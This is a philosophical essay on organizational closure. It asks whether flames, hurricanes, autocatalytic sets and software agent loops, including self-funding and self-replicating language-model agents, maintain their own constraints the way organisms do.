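To apply the definitions, an investigator picks a process and a time scale, then identifies the constraints, which are the things that affect the process without changing during it. The investigator then finds out what produces or repairs each constraint, and whether any of the other constraints steers that production. Brown and Vittadello test each arrow in a diagram of processes by asking whether the second process would stop if the first were absent, and whether the two physically interact over some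 interval. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that a diagram only proposes candidates. Evidence that a real system works that way has to come from its materials, its timing and what happens when someone intervenes.

Nobody has done this for a whole organism. Montévil and Mossio call a complete list of an organism's mutually dependent constraints a "theoretical horizon" of biology, meaning something that biologists can approach but not usually reach. *Biological Organization*, a short book that develops the same theory, shows how quickly the list grows. Following glucose through a mammal involves at least seven processes, from taking up food to making new glucose in the liver, and each has its own constraints. An incomplete map can mislead by leaving out the part that would close a loop, or by showing a dependence as direct when it runs through several other steps.

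The verdict also depends on how the investigator describes the system. ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, is not a constraint on a reaction that it powers, because the reaction consumes it. Yet Montévil and Mossio count it as a constraint on the transfer of energy from the breakdown of sugar to that reaction, because the ATP is back in its original state when the transfer is complete. Whether ATP counts as a constraint therefore depends on where the process is taken to begin and end. Someone studying software would face a similar choice, such as whether to examine a single call to a model or a month of calls.

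Critics argued in 2020 that this undermines the theory. According to *Biological Organization*, they objected that there may be no single correct way to identify constraints, so whether a system has closure would depend on what the investigator wants to explain. Montévil and Mossio had already accepted part of this objection, since by their definition something is a constraint only relative to a process and a time scale. But they deny that the level of detail in the description usually matters too. For example, a blood vessel has the same tubular shape whether we describe it as a smooth surface or as a collection of cells.

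Their answer deals with the simpler cases. Once we fix the process and the time scale, whether the vessel changes shape is a factual question. But the definitions don't specify which processes to pick or how finely to divide them, and the ATP example shows that these choices can matter.

Brown and Vittadello offer a partial remedy, a method for comparing descriptions. They take two well-known models of the cell that divide its activities differently, so that neither translates directly into the other. They then build a more detailed diagram with five processes: nutrient transport, membrane maintenance, protein folding, ion transport and the remaining chemistry. This diagram maps onto both models, and every loop in either model corresponds to a loop in the diagram. The two models therefore differ in how they group the cell's processes, but not in whether they represent the cell as maintaining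 itself. Brown and Vittadello acknowledge that the method cannot separate living from non-living systems, but critics and defenders can use it to check whether a particular loop depends on the choice of description.

The directness requirement has also attracted criticism. Some enzymes start working only when the molecule they act on binds to them and changes their shape. If that molecule comes from outside the cell, an outside constraint controls the last step in making the enzyme active. The enzyme then seems not to depend directly on anything in the cell, which would exclude it from the cell's closed set. That is an odd result for such a typical part of a cell. One reply is that the definition requires only one aspect of the enzyme to depend directly on the cell, and the number of enzyme molecules depends directly on the cell's mRNA. But this weakens the requirement, because the more aspects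 we can choose from, the easier it is to find one that passes. Dropping directness would be worse, since it would let in the hunters and cooks and many other loose partnerships.

Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, objects that theories of this family attribute functions too liberally, and argues that three attempts to avoid the problem fail. Panic disorder is one case in this debate. A panic attack can leave a person more anxious, which makes another attack more likely, so the disorder helps keep itself going. If self-maintenance gives a part its function, panic attacks would seem to have the function of causing more panic attacks.

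*Biological Organization* replies that panic is a cycle of processes. The constraints that make it possible, such as the nervous system, exist because of the rest of the body, and panic attacks don't build or repair them. In the ring of C₂, C₃ and C₄, by contrast, each member helps to produce another.

The reply is convincing for panic, because biologists know a good deal about how bodies build nervous systems. But it relies on the distinction between constraints and processes, so it is less secure wherever that distinction depends on how we describe the system.

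*Biological Organization* also argues that closure alone leaves out too much of what organisms do. A cell could not safely run all its processes whenever it had the materials. The bacterium *Synechococcus*, for instance, has to photosynthesise and capture nitrogen from its surroundings at different times because the two activities exclude each other. Cells also make many proteins only when they need them. The book therefore adds regulation, in which special constraints switch other constraints on and off or adjust them to suit the conditions. Montévil and Mossio's definitions allow for this, since they imply that every organism has closure but not that everything with closure is an organism.

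## Why flames are said to lack what organisms have

A closed set of constraints needs at least two members, because each has to depend on another. Moreno, Mossio and Bich argue that a flame or a hurricane produces at most one constraint, which is the flame or hurricane itself. The whole distinction between dissipative structures and organisms depends on this argument, and some of its premises are much stronger than others.

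### The argument

In a dissipative structure, a huge number of molecules form one large-scale pattern, which affects what each molecule does. For example, a molecule in a heated layer of liquid turns clockwise or anticlockwise depending on which convection cell it is in. Mossio and Bich treat the pattern as a single large-scale constraint, even though it may help to maintain itself by acting on its surroundings, as a flame does when it melts wax.

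Such structures are also simple enough to appear spontaneously when the surroundings are right, as convection cells do. By contrast, an organism such as a bacterium builds its own parts but comes from another organism. For this reason, Mossio and Bich describe organisms as maintaining themselves rather than generating themselves.

A dissipative structure has so little going on inside it that outside conditions determine most of its behaviour. Organisms, by contrast, take over some of the conditions they need, conditions "over which dissipative structures have no influence or control", according to Moreno and Mossio's book, which García-Valdecasas quotes in *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021).

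From these premises, Moreno, Mossio and Bich conclude that the parts of a flame have no functions. In their theory, a part has a function if it makes a particular contribution to keeping the whole going and the whole produces and maintains that part. The heart pumps blood, and the body that needs the blood grows and repairs the heart. To say what the heart is for, we have to distinguish its contribution from that of the lungs or the liver. If everything in a flame makes the same contribution, we can't make that distinction. Oxygen is useful to a flame because it helps keep the flame going, but it has no function there because the flame doesn't make it.

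The number of ingredients does not affect this. A candle flame contains many kinds of molecule and a convection cell may contain only one, but in both cases all the molecules contribute to the same pattern. In their earlier writing on functions, Moreno and Mossio used "closure" for any circular relation between a pattern and its molecules, so flames had closure and lacked only "differentiation", meaning distinct contributions from distinct parts. They have since narrowed the meaning of closure, but they exclude flames for the same reason.

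The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that there is only one constraint. Spontaneous appearance is at most a sign of simplicity, because the definition of closure doesn't rule out a closed set that forms by chance. Outside conditions also determine a good deal about organisms, such as whether a bacterium survives in a drying pond. The argument is therefore in trouble if a flame or a hurricane produces two constraints that maintain each other, and stronger than it needs to be if it produces none.

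### Does a flame constrain itself at all?

Mossio and Bich report that the literature is divided on this. Ilya Prigogine thought that dissipative structures can withstand some disturbances and manage their exchanges with the environment. Bickhard's account of the candle also implies that the flame helps sustain itself. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo, a philosopher of biology, explicitly says that several constraints maintain the dissipative pattern and that the pattern produces at least one of them.

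On the other side are the physicists Philip Anderson, Daniel Stein and James Crutchfield, and the systems theorists Gianfranco Minati and Eliano Pessa. Anderson and Stein's paper compares the order that appears in equilibrium phase changes, such as freezing, with the order in systems far from equilibrium, according to the editor's abstract reproduced in *dissipative structures*. As Mossio and Bich summarise this side, the collective motion simply follows from the outside constraints, the ingredients and a suitable starting state. On this view, an attractor describes where the motion ends up but doesn't cause it, just as the lowest point of a bowl doesn't pull on a marble. Anyone who says that a hurricane determines its own behaviour is then projecting self-determination onto it.

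The sceptics seem right about attractors, but their argument relies heavily on the phrase "a suitable starting state". For a candle, that state includes whether it is already lit, so the conditions that are supposed to explain the flame include a flame. If chance played no part, a bacterium's future would also follow from its surroundings and its exact present state, but nobody concludes from this that its enzymes do nothing. The argument works better for convection cells, which soon return in the same liquid if somebody stops them.

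Virgo (2015), in *Towards an enactive origin of life*, compares the conditions in which a structure can form with those in which it can persist. For a human being, the conditions for forming are far more specific, since a person can live in many places where no person could arise from scratch. The difference is smaller for a candle flame, which needs only a match to start it, and slight for a convection cell. The larger the difference, the more a structure's persistence depends on its already being there. The comparison also weakens the premise about spontaneous appearance, because it makes spontaneity a matter of degree.

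Mossio and Bich leave the dispute open, although they had elsewhere defended the view that dissipative structures constrain themselves. They accept that, if that view is right, flames are goal-directed in the minimal sense that their effects help to explain why they exist. A candle is still burning partly because its flame vaporises wax. This doesn't require the flame to want anything. Even if flames are goal-directed in this sense, they write, a flame's causal arrangement would have almost nothing else in common with an organism's. Their case for distinguishing flames from organisms therefore holds whichever side is right, provided that a flame produces no more than one constraint.

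### Looking for parts in a candle and a hurricane

That proviso looks false at first, because flames and hurricanes seem to have different parts with different jobs. In a candle flame, heat melts the wax, the vapour burns and a current brings in oxygen. In a hurricane, air rises in the eyewall and loses heat in the outflow.

The definitions of a constraint and of dependence give us a way to check each candidate.

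| Candidate | What it affects | Does it stay unchanged meanwhile? | Does the structure produce or maintain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax vapour | Burning | No, it burns | Yes |
| Heat from the flame | Melting and vaporising of wax | No, the wax absorbs it | Yes |
| Exposed wick | Supply of fuel | Nearly, over a few seconds | Only its length |
| Rising current of gas | Supply of oxygen | Yes, as a pattern of flow | Yes, given gravity |
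| Eyewall and outflow | Path of the air through the storm | Yes, as patterns of flow | Yes |
| Moistened air above the sea | Strength of the downdraughts | Nearly, while one cloud forms | Yes |

A flame's vapour and heat do not count as constraints. They are more like the chemical energy in heart muscle, which each beat uses up, than like the walls and valves that direct the blood.

The wick is a harder case, because the flame trims it. But the wick doesn't need trimming to act as a constraint. An untrimmed wick still draws up wax, though it gives a larger and smokier flame. The features that let it draw up wax come from how it was manufactured.

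The rising current is harder to rule out as a constraint, because it directs oxygen to the flame and isn't changed by the arrival of any one bit of oxygen. The hot part of the flame produces the current, and the oxygen the current brings keeps that part hot. So a candle seems to contain two constraints that maintain each other.

Candles burned without a convection current on the space shuttle, but Moreno and Mossio can't use this to argue that the current has no function, because their own theory allows a part to have a function without being indispensable. Eyes, for example, have a function even though blind people survive.

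A better reply is that a constraint must act on a different timescale from the one on which it is produced. Gas passes through a candle flame in a fraction of a second, so the hot region and the current both need renewing about as fast as they act. The overall pattern of flow lasts, and the hot region and the current are two aspects of that pattern. This way of counting constraints seems reasonable, but it depends on how we choose to describe the flame.

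Much the same is true of the eyewall and the outflow, since air that rises through one later passes through the other. With the mill and the oven, it was easy to separate supplying something with material from building it, but this is harder with structures made of moving air. An eyewall consists of rising moist air, so supplying it with moist air is maintaining it. The storm's defenders could use this to argue that the storm has several parts that maintain one another. Moreno and Mossio could answer that the eyewall and the outflow are stretches of a single circulation.

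The moistened air is a more serious problem for them. In Emanuel's explanation of how storms start, air moistened by earlier clouds weakens the downdraughts from later ones. A single cloud barely changes this moist air, which outlasts the clouds that produced it. The surface wind supplies those clouds with water vapour, and it would fade without the moist air. So the moist air and the surface wind need each other, though they are in different places, work at different speeds and do different jobs.

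The remaining way to exclude them is to require direct dependence. Wind speeds up evaporation, but the vapour then has to rise, condense and partly evaporate again before it moistens the air above. The wind doesn't control the last step, so strictly the pair fails this requirement. But the exclusion then depends heavily on directness, which Montévil and Mossio require without a theoretical justification.

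This objection therefore refutes the general claim that a dissipative structure contributes to its own upkeep in only one way. The claim is plausible for convection cells and defensible for candles, but a hurricane has at least the beginnings of a division of labour. A hurricane is still very different from a bacterium, because its wind and moist air are temporary conditions of the atmosphere, and almost everything else it relies on, including the warm sea and the cold upper air, existed before it.

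### Is it only a difference of degree?

Virgo thinks the search for a dividing line has distracted people. When critics raised examples such as typhoons, Maturana and Varela revised their definition of life to exclude such cases and gave more weight to the cell membrane. Virgo calls this a mistake, because what typhoons share with cells is more interesting than what separates them. Even a living cell has no hard edge at the molecular level, since molecules constantly cross its membrane. Virgo and Simon McGregor had already proposed studying hurricanes, and even photocopiers, with the methods biologists use on organisms.

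His best evidence is a computer model called the Gray–Scott system. It is a grid of small squares, each holding some amount of two chemicals, U and V. They react as follows:

U + 2V → 3V

Two molecules of V turn one molecule of U into a third V, so V promotes its own production by consuming U. The model adds fresh U to every square, V gradually decays, and both chemicals spread into neighbouring squares. Depending on the rates, V may form lines, chaotic patterns or separate spots.

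A spot has a recognisable layout, which Virgo calls its "anatomy". V is concentrated in the middle, where it has used up most of the U. More U diffuses in from the surroundings, while V diffuses outwards and decays. Virgo calls this balance of reactions and flows the spot's "metabolism". The spot recovers from a small disturbance, sometimes in a slightly different place, but a large one destroys it.

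Moreno and Mossio's argument applies well to this case. V counts as a constraint on the reaction because the two V molecules that take part are still there at the end. But V is the only constraint the spot produces, and it only makes more of itself. The spot's middle and edge don't have different functions in the required sense.

Then Virgo adds a third chemical, W, which feeds on V in the same way that V feeds on U:

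V + 2W → 3W

With suitable rates, W forms a tail, and the spot keeps moving away from it. The tail's direct effect is only harmful, because it consumes the V that the spot is made of. But it also makes the spot move, and Virgo describes environments in which a spot can survive only with a tail. In such an environment, the tail depends on the spot for V, the spot depends on the tail to keep moving, and a new pair can form only where both V and W are present.

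Strictly by the definitions, the pair does not have closure. W steers the reaction that makes W, and V contributes only raw material to it. V steers the reaction that makes V. Each depends directly on itself and only indirectly on the other. Still, it would be odd to deny that the tail makes a contribution of its own. As with the hurricane's moist air, the pair does not qualify because the definitions require direct dependence.

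The usual reply to arguments from degree is that a gradual change can still lead to a sharp threshold, as when water warms gradually but boils at a particular temperature. In the passage that García-Valdecasas quotes, Moreno and Mossio similarly claim that a qualitative change from minimal to collective self-determination accompanies a quantitative increase in complexity. The number of constraints in a system is always a whole number, and two constraints either maintain each other or do not.

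That reply works where we can already say what the constraints are. It helps less with the hurricane or the spot and its tail, where it is unclear what to count as a constraint and how direct the dependence has to be. Virgo's objection does show that some systems have a division of labour without closure, and that a theory that sorts everything into flames and organisms will misdescribe them. But it gives no reason to think that a candle flame has a lesser degree of what a bacterium has. A plain spot has an anatomy and a metabolism and recovers from small disturbances, but it has no division of labour.

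Spots also show that being a distinct individual is different from having distinct parts. Some sand dunes are clearly separate, others merge into continuous ridges, and some are hard to classify, but we can't infer from this whether a dune contains parts that maintain one another. *Thermodynamics and the structure of living systems* (Virgo, 2011) used simulations to study how living matter might have split into separate organisms. The hypothesis was that this may happen where the energy supply shrinks as the system as a whole draws more from it. If so, simple physical conditions might explain why there are separate individuals without explaining their internal organization.

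### Autocatalytic sets, between flame and cell

Chemistry offers a case that is closer to organisms than any flame. An autocatalytic set is a group of molecules in which each one speeds up the production of another member of the group. Suppose that A catalyses the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A:

A → B → C → A

The arrows mean "helps to produce", not "turns into". Each molecule speeds up the reaction that makes the next and comes out unchanged, while other chemicals supply the raw material. All three are therefore constraints. Each depends directly on another and helps to produce another, so they satisfy the definition of closure, although few people would call a solution of them alive.

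Mossio and Bich do not try to exclude this case. They know of no clear example of a closed chemical network outside living things, though they mention autocatalytic sets as theoretical and computational models of one. They expect that any such network made in the laboratory would have to be so complex that it would lie on the edge of biology anyway. They may be right, but this is a prediction about chemistry and doesn't follow from the definition.

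A system can therefore have closure without a rich division of labour. The three molecules catalyse different reactions, but they all do the same general kind of work, making catalysts. In the simplest set, a single catalyst makes copies of itself. Moreno and Mossio deny that it has a function, for the same reason that they deny functions to the parts of a flame. They then imagine that some of the catalysts begin to produce another kind of molecule, which forms a membrane. The membrane keeps the raw materials concentrated around the catalysts, which go on producing it. The catalysts and the membrane now make clearly different contributions, so it makes sense to say what each is for.

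Moreno's *On the origin of autonomy* fits this into an account of how chemistry could have led to life. The account begins with autocatalytic cycles, which have what he calls "minimal organizational closure" because the catalyst helps drive the cycle and thereby maintains itself. In the next stage, different kinds of constraints, such as catalysts and membranes, begin to regenerate one another. Such a network can vary much more than a simple cycle because it makes the constraints that control its chemistry.

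This flexibility is also a danger, because a slight change in one catalyst may alter the membrane, which then affects the other catalysts, and so on through the network. Moreno expects that an unregulated network would drift and probably soon fall apart. The last stage is therefore regulation, in which the system makes further constraints that act on its existing ones. These regulators must be partly independent of what they regulate, since a regulator that changed with every reaction could not correct any of them. Moreno uses the term "autonomous system" only for systems with this kind of regulation.

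Moreno offers the account as a series of logical steps, not as a history of what happened on the early Earth, but it helps explain why a candle never gets past the first stage. A catalyst can add something to the system that stays there and affects later reactions. A flame turns its fuel mostly into water vapour and carbon dioxide, which drift away, so it does not accumulate parts however long it burns.

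### Does any of this amount to having a goal?

Two critics accept that organisms differ from flames but disagree with the theory about what that difference implies. One wants to attribute goals more widely than Mossio and Bich do, and the other thinks that closure does not give a system goals at all.

In *Teleology and its constitutive role for biology* (2012), Toepfer holds that concepts such as "organism" and "ecosystem" make sense only if we think in terms of ends. Mossio and Bich agree with him that explaining biological purpose by natural selection presupposes organisms that can survive and reproduce. But Toepfer also counts non-living cycles, such as the water cycle, as goal-directed. A river helps supply the clouds that feed it, so it exists partly because of what it does. This sounds much like what Mossio and Bich say about the heart.

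Mossio and Bich answer that the water cycle does not produce the slopes and sunshine that control it, whereas a body without a working heart soon loses its blood vessels too. They think larger climate systems that include living things might turn out to have closure, and they warn against confusing these systems with the water cycle alone. An obvious candidate would be a forest that depends on rain and also returns a lot of moisture to the air.

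The answer is a good reason to separate the two cases, but it doesn't quite refute Toepfer. He could accept every fact about slopes and sunshine and still call any circle of mutual dependence "goal-directed". The term would then cover the water cycle, a candle and a dog, so we would need another one for what the dog has and the water cycle lacks. His objection is therefore mostly about what to call "goal-directed", and it doesn't remove the difference between cycles and closure.

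García-Valdecasas raises a deeper problem for Mossio and Bich's claim that a closed system has norms of its own because it must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. García-Valdecasas argues that norms require a beneficiary, someone or something for whose good the activity takes place, and that closure doesn't supply one. In the set of A, B and C, for example, the molecules of A that the cycle produces are not the ones that started it. The only other candidates are the type of molecule and the set as a whole, and García-Valdecasas regards both as abstractions.

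He adds that the theory confuses being necessary for something with being there for its sake. Hearts are necessary for circulating oxygen, but they are also necessary for heart attacks, and nobody thinks hearts exist in order to have heart attacks. This example fails because the theory requires an effect to help maintain the thing that produces it, and heart attacks do the opposite.

García-Valdecasas also argues that a network of constraints becomes a single individual only if some higher-order constraint unifies it and keeps it from falling apart, and that Moreno and Mossio's theory doesn't include one. But Moreno does describe second-order constraints that act on the others and hold the system together. These are ordinary components that the system makes, so they may not be quite what García-Valdecasas has in mind, but they meet much of his requirement.

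In place of closure, García-Valdecasas recommends a theory called teleodynamics, due to the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Its starting point is that self-organizing structures tend to destroy what sustains them. The website *Teleodynamics* gives the example of a whirlpool in a bath, which helps the water drain faster and so brings about its own end. Deacon's model of how life might escape this is the "autogen", a hypothetical structure rather like a virus without genes. It combines two processes:

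1. A set of molecules catalyse one another's production, and one by-product is a molecule that assembles itself into a shell.
2. The shell closes around the catalysts, which cuts them off from fresh material and stops the reactions before they have used up everything nearby.

If the shell later breaks where raw materials are available, the reactions restart and build a new one. Each process therefore supplies what the other needs and also limits it. García-Valdecasas considers the resulting whole the beneficiary, and denies that candle flames, tornadoes, convection cells or autocatalytic sets have any goals.

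The claim about self-destruction is too sweeping. García-Valdecasas derives it from a principle of maximum entropy production, under which such systems use up differences in energy or materials as fast as possible. Virgo is more cautious, and reports climate evidence that the principle holds in at least some cases under particular boundary conditions. Using up one's supplies also doesn't separate flames from organisms very well, since bacteria in a sealed dish of sugar will eat the sugar and starve.

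The main objection still stands. If a system will cease to exist unless it does something, that is a causal fact. It doesn't follow that the system *ought* to do it, or that ceasing to exist would be bad for the system. If it did, a flame ought to vaporise wax, and Mossio and Bich accept roughly that conclusion if flames constrain themselves. Calling the norm "intrinsic" identifies its source but doesn't explain why it is more than a description of what keeps the system going.

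The autogen probably does no better. It stops its own reactions in time and rebuilds itself after damage, which no flame can do, but a critic can still ask why survival benefits it. García-Valdecasas responds to the charge that his account assumes what it sets out to explain. He replies that any theory of goals has to explain benefit in physical terms. That describes the task fairly, but both theories still need to explain how persisting gives a system something at stake. This matters for agency because an agent is supposed to succeed or fail by its own standards.

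## Testing a software loop for closure

Whether or not persisting gives a system anything at stake, we can look at a particular program and ask whether it has closure. The definitions of constraint, dependence and closure come down to five questions, which anyone who can read the code and watch the program run could try to answer:

1. What does the loop use up or transform, and who supplies it?
2. What steers a single step and comes out of that step unchanged?
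3. Which of those steering things did the loop itself make or repair?
4. Would they disappear, or stop working, if the loop stopped?
5. Do at least two of them, doing different jobs, depend directly on each other?

This procedure applies the definitions, but nobody has published it as a test or tried it on a range of programs. The question about stopping also adds a requirement to the four definitions in Montévil and Mossio, which require only that one constraint help produce or maintain another. The added requirement, that the parts would otherwise run down, comes from enactivism, a school of thought about life and mind that grew out of Maturana and Varela's work.

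A loop is a mere cycle if its output returns as its input but its activity maintains none of the conditions it runs on. It is flame-like if its activity maintains at least one condition that it needs and that would otherwise lapse, but it contains no differentiated constraints that maintain each other. It is closed if it contains two or more differentiated constraints that maintain each other, as a pair or in a longer ring, and that would deteriorate without the loop's activity.

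Ordinary software includes examples of the simpler cases. A program that repeatedly halves a number is a mere cycle, because the halving does nothing to keep the program going. Some servers grant access only for a short period, called a lease, so a program that needs the access has to keep renewing it. Such a program is flame-like in a small way, because the lease lapses soon after the program stops. Everyday programs that are closed are much harder to find.

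A loop can produce a lot without producing any of its own constraints. An agent that builds websites for customers resembles a car factory, which *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) gives as an example of an "allopoietic" machine, one organised to make something other than itself. Running for weeks without help doesn't show closure either, because it is evidence only about how a system acts. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, in *Autonomy*, distinguish this behavioural autonomy from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how a system is put together.

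### What comes from outside

Nearly every agent loop relies on the same few things. The table separates the supplies that it uses up from the constraints.

| What the loop relies on | Supply or constraint? | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Supply | Outside |
| Account credit | Supply | Outside, apart from anything the agent earns |
| Hardware | Constraint | Outside |
| Model weights | Constraint | Outside, from the company that trained the model |
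| Harness code | Constraint | Outside, unless the agent edits it |
| Tools and online services | Constraint | Outside, unless the agent writes a tool |
| Starting prompt | Constraint, while it stays in the input | Outside |
| Accumulated text | Constraint on the next call | Mostly within |
| Notes in a memory file | Constraint on later sessions | Mostly within |

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to have agents earn the credit they run on. They ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Every call to a model reduced a budget, and running out counted as death. The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, but none earned enough to continue, so the researchers started paying an allowance of $15 a day. The only sale they report is a book of an agent's essays, which brought in $5. The researchers also created accounts for the agents and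 repaired failures, and they do not claim that the result achieved closure or autopoiesis.

Rubin and colleagues consider the features of current AI systems that look most like closure. Models adapt to the text in front of them, agents respond to the results of their own tool use, stored memory carries over between sessions, and training on human feedback produces stable dispositions. They call all of these engineered approximations, because the objectives, training, computers and energy come from outside, and the feedback loops don't regenerate the constraints that make them possible.

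In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Hintze answers a similar objection by pointing out that no known organism builds itself from scratch either. People need amino acids from their food, and a virus takes its whole metabolism from its host. But Hintze is asking whether language models could be alive in the sense of being able to evolve, which does not require closure, so the virus is not much help for this test. A bacterium is a better comparison because it takes in sugar but makes nearly all of its own constraints. An agent loop takes in nearly all of its constraints, along with its power and credit.

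The point about regeneration is therefore the stronger part of Rubin and colleagues' case. It holds for most entries in the table, but each loop needs its own check because some loops make things that others receive ready-made.

*The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) argues that a strictly designed system can hardly be autonomous. Its actions either leave its identity as the designer made it or change that identity, in which case the identity is no longer the result of direct design. On this view, engineers could still bring about artificial autonomy, but only indirectly, by setting up conditions and leaving some of the outcome open. A harness that an agent has rewritten many times might fit this description, but a typical harness, which the agent never edits, does not.

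### A program that makes its own weights

Hintze built small programs that produce model weights, which an ordinary agent never alters. The simplest starts from a 1,791-byte text called a genome. When run as a program, the genome trains a language model with about 1.2 million parameters to reproduce the genome's text. The trained model then writes out a new copy, which trains the next model. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI coding agent, wrote the original genome.

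Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and took 20 copies of the genome from each model. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the copies were exact, and the errors in the rest all broke the program. Hintze also added comments to the genome, which the computer copies but does not execute as code. A harmless error then appeared in one model's comments and passed to all 20 of its offspring.

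The genome steers the training and survives it unchanged. The weights steer the writing of the next genome and also survive unchanged. Each helps to make the other's successor, with different jobs and no step in between:

genome → weights → genome

This ring meets the definitions of closure in the same way as the autocatalytic set of A, B and C. A software environment that Hintze calls "the box" runs each genome and prompts each model, but closure allows outside constraints of this kind.

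One objection is that no model in the lineage maintains itself, because each one only has descendants. *Short remarks on organizational closure* (Braga, 2025) offers a possible answer, which is that closure requires the organization to continue but not any particular constraint. Even so, only the lineage would be closed, not any single model. A more serious problem is that nothing in the lineage wears out. If somebody switches off the machine, the latest genome and weights stay on the disk, and the lineage could restart from them a year later.

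### Do the parts need renewing?

In a living cell, proteins break down all the time, including the ones that make new proteins. If the cell stopped replacing them, it would soon be unable to replace anything, so its activity keeps it in existence. When an agent loop stops, its weights, harness and saved files stay as they were, like the parts of the dismantled computer that Montévil and Mossio mention. They do not depend on the loop's activity to persist. On this argument, even if such parts all produced one another in a closed circle, the loop would not be maintaining itself, because the parts would have lasted anyway.

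Enactivists call the missing property precariousness. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) explains that they insist on it because preserving an identity has to be an activity of the system rather than an inert property. *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) reports a definition from Di Paolo and Thompson, under which the whole system cannot exist if any relation that enables it fails. This is too strict if taken literally, since people can live with one kidney. The objection to software requires only the weaker claim that a system's parts run down unless the system renews them.

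The weights and harness remain when a loop stops, but that doesn't rule out the loop being flame-like. Wax and wick also remain when a candle goes out, and the flame was still maintaining itself while it burned. For a loop to be flame-like, its running exchange has to be precarious, as the burning is in a flame.

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, argue that how a system is fragile depends on which of its aspects are hardwired from the start and which emerge and fall apart without upkeep. They examine a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that become live or dead by fixed rules. A live square stays alive only if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. The glider is a pattern of five live squares that travels diagonally across the grid. It can break down within the game, but the grid and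 its rules can't. In an agent loop, the weights and the harness are usually hardwired, so we have to look for anything precarious in what the loop produces as it runs.

Once an agent's context window is full, a fact stays in it only if the model keeps restating it or includes it in a summary. The loop's own activity can therefore prevent a real loss. But unlike a cell's parts, which break down when the cell stops working, the text drops out only while the loop is running.

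Account credit is unusual in the same way, because an agent that makes no calls spends nothing. The OpenLife researchers partly avoided this by waking the agents on a schedule. At first one agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. That is closer to an animal's metabolism, which uses energy even at rest. But the researchers imposed the schedule, and they later let the agents change it.

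Expiring credentials are a better example. A program that logs in to an online service often receives a digital key that stops working after a set time, whether or not the program is running, so a loop that renews its key maintains something that would otherwise lapse. This decay is artificial, since an administrator could switch the expiry off, but while the expiry is in force, a loop that fails to renew its key loses access. The example is weak because the service issues the new key and the loop only requests it, so an outside constraint controls the last step. Renewing a key can make a loop flame-like, but two such keys would not be closed unless each directly helped produce the other.

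Other programs can also overwrite a loop's files, change its settings or delete its working folder. A loop that repeatedly restores them is doing real repair, and this damage continues even when the loop is idle. Whether this makes the files precarious depends on the machine. They might last an hour on a busy shared server but years on an undisturbed disk.

Researchers in artificial life have built decay into their programs. Moreno and colleagues cite a 1974 simulation by Varela and others as a good early model of circular organization. In it, a catalyst turns simulated particles into links, which join to form a membrane around the catalyst. Links also disintegrate at random, so the membrane lasts only because new links keep filling the gaps. The catalyst never decays and nothing in the simulation makes it, so the model shows a precarious membrane but not full closure.

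*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (Masumori, Sato and Ikegami, 2026) studies a grid of cells that grows into a picture of a lizard and maintains it. Each cell holds 16 numbers and updates them according to its neighbours, using a trained rule with about 8,000 parameters. When the researchers blanked out a patch of the lizard, it grew back. They then blocked small updates in cells beyond a certain radius, which made up about a quarter of the living cells, and the repair was significantly worse. They call this "precarious self-maintenance".

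The experiment shows that repair depends on continuing activity well away from the damage. It is weaker evidence of precariousness, because a cell that doesn't update keeps its old numbers. If every cell stopped updating, the lizard would freeze rather than fall apart. The Game of Life is a stricter test of precariousness, since its rules remove any live square without the right number of live neighbours.

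These replies show that parts of a program can need renewing, so it would be a mistake to reject all software on the ground that its parts don't. The replies apply best to keys and shared files, and hardly at all to weights or harness code, which determine most of the behavior in most loops.

### Is the loop dissipative, or only the computer?

Even a program with decaying parts may be missing a physical feature of autonomous systems, their need for energy. Moreno and colleagues hold that such systems have to be dissipative and far from equilibrium, and they complain that most models of autonomy had left energy out. Leaving it out hides how hard it is to separate a real cell's upkeep from its interactions with its surroundings. A cell has to pump ions across its membrane to control how much water enters, or it may burst. The pumping takes energy from reactions inside the cell, and those reactions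 can continue only if the cell stays intact.

A computer running an agent loop is dissipative, since it turns electricity into heat and stops without power. The loop also fits the definition of a dissipative structure, because its ordered series of calls exists only while current flows. But the changing digits on an electric clock fit the definition too, so meeting it shows very little. Unlike a flame, which helps supply its own fuel, an agent loop ordinarily does nothing to maintain its supply of electricity.

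Some physical renewal takes place inside the machine. Working memory typically stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, and dedicated circuits rewrite it many times a second. An agent's text stays in working memory only because of this rewriting. But the circuits do the same for every program, including one that has frozen, and the agent's loop contributes nothing to their work. The computer's engineers have in effect removed the decay that an organism would have to counteract itself.

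That is also why an operator can pause a program and resume it later from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a flame. A related problem arises in Beer's earlier work on patterns in the Game of Life. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) explains that, by Beer's method, a pattern whose closure breaks off and then recovers has lost its identity. One alternative is to require only the potential for closure. A paused program would then remain the same system, but by similar reasoning a blown-out candle would still have its flame, because it could burn again.

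Some organisms also survive being paused, so pausing is not a decisive test. Freeze-dried bacteria can sit in a sealed vial for years and grow again when somebody adds water and food. They differ from software when they are active. A growing bacterium has to keep replacing its proteins, while a model's weights are the same after a million calls as before the first.

An agent loop has real effects. If it spends money, the account has less money in it, and the text in its input is a physical state of a chip that affects what the model produces next. People who say that software can only simulate closure usually have in mind models like the 1974 membrane, where a link "decays" only in the sense that the program changes a record of it. If an agent loop contained constraints that maintained one another, they would be real constraints, even though they consisted of text and permissions instead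 of proteins. López-Díaz and Gershenson would still ask whether the system can materially rebuild its constraints or only operates within rules that somebody else has fixed. Most agent loops do the second, though one that rewrites its own harness does a little of the first.

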